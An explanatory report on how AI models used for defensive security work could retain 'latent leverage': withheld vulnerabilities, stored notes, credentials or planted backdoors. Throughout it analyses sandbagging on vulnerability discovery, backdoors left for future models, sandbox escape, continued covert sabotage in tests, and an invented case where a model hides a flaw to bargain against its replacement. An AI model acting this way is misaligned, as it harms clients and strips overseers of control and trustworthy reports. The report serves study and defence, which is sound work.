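# Latent leverage from defensive AI work: knowledge, access and vulnerabilities an AI system could keep

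## What defensive AI work is and what a model could keep from it

Defensive AI work uses AI models to find and repair weaknesses, or to prepare protection, for the people an attacker would target. Most of it so far concerns software. A model checks a program's code for flaws that would let an intruder in, and suggests repairs. Models also help protect infrastructure such as power and water systems, and support biodefence, which is preparation against natural or deliberate outbreaks of disease. The work usually involves showing a model where its clients are weak. Latent leverage is knowledge, access or vulnerabilities that an AI system holds unused and could later use to extract concessions. The worry is that a model could still have some after finishing a defensive job.

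In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually skilled at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example of defensive work. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to break into. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic told the maintainers, and they fixed it.

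A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. The OpenBSD bug was one until Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes another, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

Findings like these are dual-use (useful for both protection and attack). When Mythos Preview finds a bug, its report includes steps to reproduce it and a small working exploit. A maintainer needs these to confirm that the bug is real, but an attacker would want them too. Defensive and offensive skills are also hard to separate. Carlini and colleagues report that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic had not specifically trained it for either.

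An invented example illustrates latent leverage. Suppose a water company has a model inspect the software that runs its pumps. The model finds two serious flaws, reports one, and leaves a note about the other in a file that later sessions can read. Months later, the company decides to replace the model, and the model offers to reveal the second flaw if the company keeps it in service. Without the note, the later session would have nothing to offer unless it found the flaw again.

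### How far the work has gone

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, which it did not put on general sale. These organizations can use the model to search their own systems and widely shared software for flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

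The program grew quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, reports roughly 50 initial partners and adds about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

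The total of about 200 is probably too low by now. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described Glasswing access as still expanding. In October, the company enlarged its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with fewer restrictions, and began moving Glasswing members into it. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* lists three levels of access, the first of which is open even to independent researchers and bug bounty hunters.

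Many more organizations use the model indirectly. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through a product named Claude Security. It reports findings and suggests patches, and a person must approve every patch. The scans now run on a newer version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also vets security researchers and organizations before giving them its stronger models.

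Government use is harder to establish because much of the public information comes from unnamed officials. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources saying that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence, was using Mythos, although the Defense Department had moved to cut Anthropic off two months earlier. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but other organizations with access mostly used it to scan their own systems.

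In June, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official added that Mythos could not necessarily exploit the flaws as quickly as it found them. Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed it to the head of the NSA. The official's account is safer to rely on. It also fits The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), which describes the test as agencies probing their own defences and adds that the NSA is authorized to keep using Mythos on classified networks.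 Anthropic has not disclosed what the test found.

TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then in tests on Microsoft's, and then explored using it in offensive operations. If that is right, the agency went from defensive to offensive work with the same model within a few months.

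The largest deployment by headcount is GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for commercial AI models. Much of its use is office work, so its user numbers are a poor measure of defensive work, but they do indicate how many people now bring military information to these models. The department counted 1.3 million users in May. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, quoted an official who said that by September 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher number. The two September figures conflict, because one week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. The lower figure may have been out of date.

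GenAI.mil serves the department's unclassified network. The department has a separate tier for secret material, Impact Level 6, and above it Impact Level 7, a label that Breaking Defense (2026) describes as semi-official. In May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would deploy AI at both levels. These were agreements rather than working systems, and some of the companies were still settling details at the time. In September, the official whom Harper quoted still described extending frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a future step. If the reports about the NSA are correct, models work on some classified networks, but nobody outside government can say how widely.

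### What remains when a session ends

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed during training. During a session, software gives the model text, such as instructions, code and the results of tests it has run, and the model produces more text. This does not change the weights, so the next session starts from the same ones. The model therefore keeps nothing from one job to the next unless it has somewhere else to store information.

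In practice, information from the work is often stored somewhere else. The most direct place is the model's weights, if a developer later trains the model on material from the work. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), Defense Department data has reportedly been used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Training on a document does not guarantee that a model can reproduce it, so this route is less reliable than a written note. It is also the hardest to inspect, because nobody can read what a model has learned directly from its weights.

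A more mundane way for a model to keep information is through memory files and notes. Many systems let a model write things down for later sessions, or feed earlier conversations back to it. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil offers file uploads and persistent chat histories. A stored conversation is a record that people hold, and it matters for the model's own leverage only if software puts it in front of the model again.

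The same goes for logs, the records of sessions that a provider or customer keeps. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* made data retention a condition of joining the company's verification program. Retained logs let someone check afterwards what a model found and what it did about it. They also contain details of vulnerabilities in other people's systems, which a break-in would expose.

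Even without remembering anything, a model can keep access through credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program log in somewhere. If a key stays valid and is stored where a later session can reach it, that session has the same access.

Finally, the patches, configuration files and automated agents a model made can stay in place for years after the session that produced them. The Defense Department said in May that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents through GenAI.mil in five months.

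Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview come close to the case where nothing carries over. Carlini and colleagues put each copy of the model in a container, a software environment isolated from the internet and other systems, along with the program under test. They gave it a short prompt to find a vulnerability. The copy read the code, ran experiments, and ended with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. Many copies worked in parallel on different files. A final copy then had to judge whether the reported bug was real and interesting, and its only information about the bug came from the report that the researchers' software gave it. If nobody reuses the container, the finding survives in the report, which is in Anthropic's files.

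A model that forgets a flaw may still be able to find it again. The search that found the OpenBSD bug took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anyone with the same model and code could repeat it for a similar sum, as could a later copy of the model with enough time and computing power. Wiping a model's memory therefore protects much less than repairing the flaw. But a flaw that can be found again for $20,000 gives a model little to bargain with, because defenders can run the search too.

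### Who holds the leverage

An AI that has found thousands of secret weaknesses does not necessarily still have them. Mythos Preview found the flaws that Carlini and colleagues wrote about in April, but Anthropic held the reports. When they described flaws and exploits "that we currently have in our possession", "we" meant Anthropic's researchers. Most of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time.

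Anthropic also has ordinary commercial and political leverage because it decides who may defend themselves with the best tool. Organizations spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. This leverage does not come from any particular flaw, and it would exist even if the model kept nothing and had no goals of its own.

Anyone who obtains the model's or the company's secrets could also gain leverage. A thief who copied the archive of bug reports would have the findings without needing the model, and one who copied the weights would have the skill to look for more vulnerabilities. A state can gain this leverage by theft or by being a customer, as the reported shift at the NSA suggests.

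States can also force a company to shut down a model. A model that people can switch off is in a weaker position than the company that runs it, whatever the model knows. In June 2026 the US administration made Anthropic disable Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, worldwide after a dispute over a reported way around the safeguards, according to The Next Web. Two months later Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to business customers.

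It matters which of these holders a safeguard is meant for, because a safeguard against one can fail to protect against another or even increase the risk from it. Anthropic argues that Claude Security users, who receive only a patch or an alert, have much less chance to misuse the model than users who can prompt it directly. That seems right for human misuse, but the model still reads the customer's whole codebase, so the arrangement does not limit what it learns during the scan. Longer logs make it easier to catch a misbehaving model, but they also give a thief more to steal.

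### Hoarding and by-products

In the water-company story, the model recognizes that a flaw is valuable, leaves it out of the report, and keeps it for later. This deliberate hoarding requires the model to be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims or acts in ways its developers and users did not intend.

Leverage can also build up without any such aim. An agent told to keep careful notes will write down the flaws that the client has not fixed yet, and an administrator may forget to cancel a key. A later session, perhaps of a different model, could then have a list of open weaknesses and a way in. The usual definition of insider risk already allows for this because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, it covers harm that someone with authorized access does "wittingly or unwittingly". One of their human cases is Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco. He ran the city's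 fiber-optic network, so he had legitimate administrative access to it, and he used that access to deny others control over parts of it.

There is much stronger evidence for stores of unrepaired flaws than for deliberate hoarding by a model. Such stores exist, and Anthropic has described its own. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a model storing up findings to bargain with them. The behaviors that Pistillo and colleagues collect from research settings include blackmail and sabotage, but nothing of this kind, and they caution that what a model does in an adversarial test may not appear in real use. The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't see the records from classified networks, and a flaw that a model kept back would look exactly like one it missed in the final report.

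## Flaws left unreported or written into repairs

A model that inspects and repairs software could leave its client exposed by not reporting a flaw it found, which is a form of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). It could also plant a backdoor, which is a new flaw slipped into a repair so that it or another model can get in later. Withheld findings are probably harder to catch than backdoors, because they add no code that a reviewer could inspect.

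### Why a missing finding is hard to notice

A client can't check whether a bug report leaves anything out, because nobody has a list of all the flaws in a program. The OpenBSD bug sat in openly published code for 27 years, and the people who read that code without reporting the bug presumably missed it. If Mythos Preview had found the bug and deliberately left it out, its report would have looked the same as one from a reader who missed it.

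Models also often miss flaws by mistake. Most runs in Anthropic's OpenBSD search must have found nothing, given how few flaws the whole search turned up. Models miss flaws even in much easier conditions. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave an open model pieces of code under 300 lines long, each containing one known flaw. When simply asked to find the flaw, the model found 98% of the easier ones and 71% of the harder ones. The researchers had picked flaws that this model could usually find, so it would probably do worse on real code.

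Given these figures, a single missed flaw is very weak grounds for accusing a model of withholding what it finds. Suppose that one model in a thousand (an invented number) withholds every hard flaw it finds, and that all the others are honest but miss 29% of them. If someone discovers a hard flaw that a model failed to report, then by Bayes' rule the odds that this model withholds findings go up by a factor of 1/0.29, or about 3.4. The probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290.

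Ten misses in a row would be much stronger evidence if they were independent, since the factor would then be 3.4 to the tenth power, or more than 200,000. But misses usually aren't independent, because a model that doesn't understand some type of bug will honestly miss every example of it. The overseer also has to know about the ten flaws to count the misses, and wouldn't know about them if the model withheld only what the overseer couldn't find. If a better scanner found the flaws years later, they would all be difficult ones, which an honest model of limited ability misses too.

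### A model trained to hold back

Finke and colleagues write that a misaligned model that scans code might "withhold its findings, i.e., sandbag, in order to exploit them later". They distinguish this failure to do the protective work itself from the worry that a model will hide a dangerous ability during testing to avoid restrictions on its release. Security reviewers seldom have a complete list of the flaws present to check the model's findings against, so a person or a weaker, trusted model has to judge the result.

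The researchers trained a small open model to report the flaws its overseer could find and withhold the rest. In its reasoning, the model treated withholding as a policy to follow and had no larger aim, such as using the flaws later. It decided what to withhold based on broad types of flaw, without working out what a particular overseer would miss.

The experiment shows that even a fairly small model can withhold knowledge selectively, so nobody can rule this out as too difficult. The experiment doesn't address whether a model would ever start doing it without such training. The researchers built their model as a test case for methods of recovering withheld knowledge, partly because natural examples are so scarce.

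There is at least one natural example of a model doing worse on purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses the risk that Mythos Preview's misaligned actions could lead to serious harm later. It describes a test of AI research ability in which the model had several possible submissions, all with unfairly high scores, and deliberately submitted one of the lower-scoring ones to look less suspicious. The model was hiding something closer to cheating than a store of useful secrets, and Anthropic mentions only one such transcript. Still, the model chose a lower score because of what an observer might think, and a scanner that withheld flaws would have to do something similar.

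### Searching its own sandbox

Anthropic depends on Mythos Preview to report bugs honestly. During training and testing, the model acts inside sandboxes that are meant to be isolated. Anthropic acknowledges that some may be misconfigured in a way that would let an attacker as skilled as Mythos Preview escape, and it increasingly uses the model to look for these weaknesses. For this reason, Anthropic expects that the model would be "somewhat likely" to fail if it tried to break out.

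This expectation holds only "absent consistent sandbagging on vulnerability discovery during red-teaming exercises". (In red-teaming, testers play the attacker to find weak points.) If the model reports every weakness it finds, staff can close them all, leaving it no known way out. But if it withholds one, the repaired sandbox will stop other attackers and still let the model through. The assurance therefore fails for a deliberately deceptive model, the case that matters most for latent leverage.

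It still has some value. The misbehavior Anthropic has seen is mostly reckless, with the model getting around an obstacle despite instructions, and closing known holes helps against that. The word "consistent" also matters, because many separate sessions would have to withhold the same weakness, and a report from any one of them would be enough to get it fixed. Without shared notes, the sessions can't easily agree on what to hide. But they all run on the same weights, so if the model were inclined to withhold a certain kind of weakness, many sessions might do so without agreeing to.

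### Backdoors for later models

The April update covers six ways Mythos Preview could make later disasters more likely. One is "code backdoors to help future misaligned models". Anthropic uses the model heavily for its own programming. In this scenario, the model adds vulnerabilities to the company's systems, and a later model finds and uses them, for example to copy its own weights to an outside server. If an engineer noticed the odd code, the model might offer a harmless explanation.

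Planted flaws would make much difference only if they added a lot to the flaws already there and were much easier for later models to notice than for Anthropic's staff. A later model far more capable than the staff could easily notice flaws they had missed, but it could probably find its own way in and would gain little from the planted ones. Anthropic concludes that the plan would take considerable skill at not raising alarms, as well as either a good deal of strategic thinking or many attempts.

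Anthropic then lists the factors that reduce the risk and rates the strength of each. It does the same for "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model repeatedly does slightly poor work on safety research. That pathway is the closest of the six to a withheld finding, though it does not cover vulnerability scanning for customers.

| What reduces the risk | Backdoors in code | Diffuse sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
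| The model probably has no inclination to do it | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | Moderate | Weak |
| Other security infrastructure | Moderate | Not listed |
| Staff do not rely on the model's work without checking it | Not listed | Moderate |
| Training that rewards good performance | Not listed | Weak |

Anthropic gives none of these factors its highest confidence. The difference in the monitoring row fits the difference between planted code and work left undone. People review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, and another Claude model checks proposed changes for obvious security holes and for differences between what a change is meant to do and what it does. Security-related code gets this review more consistently than early research code. Low-level sandbagging may need no visible planning, and the result can look like an ordinary mistake.

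A deliberate flaw in code can look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic lists writing vulnerable code among the common errors its staff know Mythos Preview makes. This makes a planted flaw harder to recognize as deliberate, but it also gives staff a reason to review the model's code carefully. If a repair comes with a machine-checked proof, the client can rule out some kinds of planted flaw without trusting whoever wrote the repair.

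Monitoring can work without catching every attempt, because staff who found even a small share of the planted flaws would look for others like them. This works only if the model plants more than one, and Anthropic has a statistical argument that it probably would. Suppose a model meets *n* good opportunities and attacks at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. For large *n*, that maximum is only about 37%. So even a model aiming for exactly one attack would, about 63% of the time, make none or at least two.

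The 63% combines two very different outcomes. With *p* = 1/*n* and many opportunities, the model attacks once in about 37% of cases, more than once in about 26%, and never in the remaining 37%. When it attacks at all, it attacks only once about 58% of the time. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to tune its rate so well, and Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos Preview is bad at acting at a chosen low rate. This supports the conclusion better than the 63% does. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the model's decisions all come from the same weights.

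Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview put a vulnerability into its code, it would most likely be a side effect of getting around a technical obstacle. The vulnerability would then be more like the forgotten key in the insider-risk cases than a deliberate hoard. A later misaligned model could still use it, but reviewers would have a better chance of finding it because nobody would have designed it to escape notice.

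The assessment covers only the model's use inside Anthropic. Anthropic excluded external use because so few customers had access in April. The three "moderate" ratings therefore don't cover patches that Mythos Preview writes for a bank or a power company, where protection depends on how carefully the customer reviews them.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In a well-documented human case, someone gained trust through useful maintenance work and then planted a backdoor. XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing data, and most Linux systems include it. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing helpful changes. The following year, several other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Many investigators suspect these accounts belonged to the same operation.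 Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with the power to publish new versions, and in February 2024 published one that contained a backdoor.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered it by accident about a month later. He noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ Utils, and published a warning on March 29. By then the bad version had reached test and fast-moving editions of several Linux distributions, but most of the widely used stable editions did not have it yet. The distributions quickly withdrew it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

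Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the access needed to do this. A model that repairs software starts with some of that access, because the client has invited it to change the code, but usually not all of it. Jia Tan could approve and publish changes, while users of Anthropic's Claude Security have to approve each patch themselves. That approval protects them only if they understand the patch, and a company that bought the service because it lacked security experts may not.

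The backdoor's discovery gives mixed support to Anthropic's argument about monitoring. After Freund's warning, developers went back through Jia Tan's earlier contributions, so one discovery led to a wider search. But the normal process had already let the backdoor into a release, and Freund found it because of a slow login on his machine, a symptom that a withheld finding wouldn't have caused.

### Starting sabotage and continuing it

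The risk depends heavily on whether a model would be inclined to hide or plant flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested a related question, whether models sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four frontier models worked as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. In its post about the study, UK AISI warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the method might not catch this.

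For Mythos Preview, the institute improved its original test and added a second one. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues applied both tests to pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and to the earlier Claude models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model acted as a research agent inside a frontier AI company.

In the improved test, the model gets a safety research task, such as adjusting the behavior or autonomy of a hypothetical future model. It has opportunities to sabotage the work, but nobody suggests that it should. The new test starts partway through a task, with a record of earlier reasoning and actions that have already begun to sabotage the research. The researchers watch whether the model continues the sabotage.

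*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage of its own accord. When sabotage was already under way, however, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, covertly in most cases. Anthropic's April update describes what appears to be the same result from an unnamed external partner, which found an early version more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to actively continue. These comparisons with older models do not show that the behavior was common.

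The test cannot support Verma and Tkeshelashvili's reading of the covert cases as a sign of scheming. Scheming normally means that a model pursues hidden aims of its own, and here the researchers had supplied the beginning of the plan. Anthropic similarly notes that the test used artificial records of bad behavior and did not directly match any of its six pathways, though it still considered the result material.

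The result may matter more for defensive work than for the situations Anthropic had in mind. Agents often take over unfinished jobs. In the water-company example, the agent that reads the note about the withheld flaw in a later session is in much the same position as a model in the continuation test. The institute tested safety research, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that one bad session or one tampered file could affect work well beyond the original job.

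### How this fits with Anthropic's finding of no hidden goals

In the same April update, Anthropic reports no evidence that Mythos Preview has coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals it would pursue consistently across many situations. This is compatible with the British results, because a model without a plan of its own can still continue a bad plan it encounters. Anthropic calls this kind of problem context-dependent misalignment and says its audits provide less evidence about it.

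Anthropic considers three explanations for the clean result. The model may have no harmful tendencies beyond those already known, it may have others that it hid, or it may have others that the tests never triggered. Anthropic judges the first explanation much more likely than the other two combined, and has moderate confidence in this.

Mythos Preview is not very good at keeping secrets, which is evidence against it hiding flaws. When researchers told it to guard a password, it could not do so reliably over long conversations. In another test, it had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length. That rate is low, but earlier Claude models succeeded roughly 0% of the time under those conditions.

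Several things make these tests a little less convincing. The model can probably tell that they are tests, and Anthropic can't rule out sandbagging. A technical error also exposed the model's private reasoning to the scoring software in about 8% of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) episodes. This may have taught the model to be more careful about what it writes in that reasoning, which monitors partly rely on.

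Verma and Tkeshelashvili also point out that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. Anthropic's best answer is its monitoring of real work inside the company, where the model was not being tested. When Anthropic also tried suppressing the model's internal signals of being in a test, some kinds of misbehavior became modestly more frequent, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

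The possibility that tests never triggered the problem is harder to dismiss. As an exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only under particular conditions. Anthropic's audit failed to detect the problem, though its monitoring caught the harmful behavior when it occurred. Audits had succeeded in all the earlier exercises, but the one that failed involved flawed code, which is what a client of a repair service would worry about.

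Anthropic's monitoring of real use flagged the model trying to lie about a forbidden workaround, or make it harder to notice, in fewer than 2 in a million completions. The severe incidents all involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. They give some reason to worry that the model will cover up after it breaks a rule, but no evidence that it was saving anything for later use.

### From "very low" to "low"

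Anthropic's overall judgment of misalignment risk became less favorable over 2026. In February, when Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6, its *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Mythos Preview had no comparable public record in April, when Anthropic rated its risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

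In August the rating rose to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The assessment also covered Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic was using heavily inside the company and did not plan to release. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in ability.

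In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the August arguments one by one. He says they still pointed to a "very low" rating, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now and agrees with the "low" rating, but he is much less convinced that the company would notice if something went wrong.

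His main example is a set of cybersecurity tests in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In three incidents, a model hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

In a separate assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The count does not include another incident, which UK AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

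Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude was concealing a vulnerability for later. They bear on withheld findings because Anthropic's case relies heavily on noticing problems. The transcripts contained evidence of internet access, so a first automated scan could search for web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Withheld flaws would be much harder to find, because a vulnerability scan report that omits a flaw contains no similar text to search for.

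## Known flaws waiting for repair

Even if models report every flaw they find, the reports create latent leverage. Anthropic's models find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them, so thousands of reports describe flaws that may still be unrepaired in widely used software. For now, this leverage belongs mainly to whoever can read the reports.

### From candidate to publication

Under coordinated disclosure, Anthropic reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publishes it only after it is repaired or a deadline passes. Each case begins as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as a distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet.

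Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is a real bug, rates its severity, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this independent check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. A maintainer may then acknowledge the report, release a patch, and publish an advisory, a public notice about the flaw.

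Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, if it was reported before the end of 2026. From January 1, 2027, they have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

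Maintainers can get extensions to these deadlines, and Anthropic reserves the right to change a deadline in unusual cases. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and gives their maintainers another 30 days. This leniency is understandable, because publishing an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers, but it means outsiders can't assume every reported flaw is public after three months. The new deadlines also don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects.

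### The November counts

The newest public counts are from November 2, 2026, and cover findings from the previous twelve months. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
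| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic therefore knew of patches for about 12% of the flaws it had reported, which leaves 4,458 without a known patch. Some of these aren't open vulnerabilities, since the direct reports may include false alarms, and maintainers may have decided that a bug wasn't worth fixing or fixed it without Anthropic learning of it. The 629 known patches protect only the users who install them.

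The direct reports in the table skip the outside review, so dividing the 5,087 reports by the 6,009 confirmed bugs would give a meaningless percentage. A more useful comparison is between the 6,009 confirmed bugs and the 1,862 that went to maintainers after review, a difference of 4,147. Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are still unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity. The true backlog from this route is probably smaller than 4,147, since the confirmed bugs include some that Anthropic later learned others had already reported.

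At least 28,365 candidates had neither gone through outside review nor gone directly to a maintainer. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but those weren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. The rest could contain many more false alarms, so applying the 94% rate to them, which gives nearly 27,000 real flaws, could overstate the number.

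The number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled since May 22, while the patched share has doubled from 6% to 12%. On that date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The comparison is slightly rough because Anthropic later stopped counting many reports that turned out to duplicate its own findings. Anthropic attributes the delay to the human work of checking flaws, reporting them, and designing and deploying patches.

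### The criticism about 198 reviews

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that this claim rested on only 198 manual reviews. Expert contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in about 90% of those reviews, and Anthropic had extrapolated from that sample.

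If the 198 reviewed reports were a random sample, the true rate of agreement would probably be within about four percentage points of 90%. How Anthropic chose the reports matters much more than how many were reviewed, because reviewing more wouldn't correct a biased selection.

Outside firms have since reviewed 6,376 findings, about 32 times as many, and confirmed 94.2% as real. This largely removes the suspicion that most of the bugs were imaginary. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous they are, because "confirmed" means only that the bug exists. The total also includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

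Tom's Hardware also pointed out that Mythos Preview had found several potential exploits in Linux but could not get past the system's other defences, and that Anthropic did not consider the old FFmpeg flaw critical. These objections matter because a bug that nobody can exploit gives its holder very little latent leverage.

### What the ledger of hashes can prove

Outsiders can't read the unpublished reports, so Anthropic publishes a hash commitment for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even the smallest change to the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long secret text from its fingerprint, or to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

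Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a pump controller in March. She writes a page about it, beginning "Version 4 accepts an empty password", and publishes only the page's fingerprint, which a hash function computes from the text. Say the fingerprint is 7c41, though real ones are much longer. In June, after the repair, she publishes the page. Anyone can now run it through the same hash function, and if the result is 7c41, she had exactly this text in March. If she had changed "Version 4" to "Version 5" in the meantime, the result would be different. The page has to contain more than one short sentence, because otherwise someone could guess the text and test the guess against the fingerprint. Anthropic's texts include the flaw's location, a description, and the steps to reproduce it.

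The dates in Anthropic's ledger are less reliable than the texts. They come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. To prove that Anthropic had a text by a certain day, an outsider would need a copy of the ledger saved on or before that day.

Readers can't tell from the ledger whether Anthropic left any flaws out. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, far fewer than the 37,966 candidates. Readers also can't tell whether the model reported every flaw it found, because Anthropic can only enter flaws it has been told about.

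Publishing the hashes makes it harder for Anthropic to drop an entry quietly. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and anyone who saves copies can check that promise and see whether an entry stays sealed for years. But Anthropic can withdraw an entry before revealing it, for example because it turned out to be a known issue. Only the hash, the date and a "withdrawn" label then remain, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic that the reason was good.

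### How long a secret flaw lasts

A secret flaw loses value when someone else finds it and gets it fixed. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the think tank RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as browsers and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20% had a second discoverer within a year.

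The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. RAND looked at flaws that their owners were keeping secret, and counted a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and his coauthors looked at reported flaws in popular programs that many researchers search. Both methods miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret.

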